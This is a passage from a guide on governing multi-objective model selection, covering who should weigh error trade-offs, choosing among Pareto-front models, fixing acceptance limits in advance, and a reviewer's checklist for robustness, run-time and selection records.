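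Different people should assess the two factors. Security specialists can estimate how often attacks will occur, and engineers can measure the error rates. Deciding how much worse one kind of accident is than another is a judgement about harm, so it should be made by people who are accountable for the harm and can consult those exposed to it. For the pneumonia model, they would include doctors and patients; for a car, the manufacturer's safety managers and the regulator.

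A committee can't approve every training weight. Engineers can tune the weights freely, as long as other people decide which measured levels of accuracy, robustness and run-time are acceptable in the finished model.

According to Sanderson and colleagues, developers without such a division may settle a conflict between principles haphazardly, letting one dominate instead of weighing the risks and benefits. Their catalogue covers ten interactions among accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency, not all of which are conflicts. They also note that training for robustness against attacks can widen the differences in accuracy between groups of people, even when the training data are balanced. An average hides such differences, so whoever approves C should see its errors for each relevant group as well as the overall 14% and 20%.

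### Choosing after the options are visible

People find it easier to compare finished models than to state weights in advance. A facilitator can show them two models at a time and ask which they would deploy. If someone prefers A to C, that choice implies a w below 0.25. If they prefer B to both, no weight on these two errors can express their preference. They may have an upper limit in mind for each error.

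Karl and colleagues list other ways to state a preference, such as an ideal result, a minimum level for each objective, or the most a person would give up on one objective to gain a unit of another. Some algorithms prompt the user for such preferences during the search and concentrate on the trade-offs the answers favour.

Others look for a "knee", a model from which a small improvement on either objective would make the other much worse. People often choose such models, and an algorithm can find them without human input. But a knee reflects the shape of the front, which depends on the available networks and data. It does not show how harmful each kind of error is.

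A team that chooses between models after seeing their results can change a limit to admit its favourite. It is safer to fix the limits before the search, discard every model that breaks one, and ask for preferences only among the rest. If no model remains, whoever changes a limit should write down why.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who receives only the final model and its scores can't tell whether it was the first candidate or the best of 500. The record should list every model the team compared and how often anyone looked at the final test data. It should also identify who chose the model, which alternatives they saw and why they chose it.

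Publishing all of this may help an attacker, since details of the architecture and training data make it easier to design harmful inputs. But secrecy is weak protection, and it prevents outsiders from finding faults. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that developers give more detail to parties they trust more, and open the system to a trusted auditor where public disclosure is impossible.

| Ask for | Reason to object |
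|---|---|
| The required level of each property, with the date and the name of whoever set it | A level is missing or changed after the results were known |
| Robust error under an independent attack that played no part in training or selection | The team used only PGD, or an attack without gradients does more damage |
| Run-time on the target device while its other programs are running | The figure is an average or comes from a different computer |
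| A reference model with the same architecture and data, trained without the extra terms | Nobody can tell what the terms cost or whether they helped |
| All weights, the ranges of the sweeps and the number of models compared | The record contains only the winning settings |
| An upper bound for each measured error, from data that played no part in the choice | The report gives a percentage without the number of test inputs |
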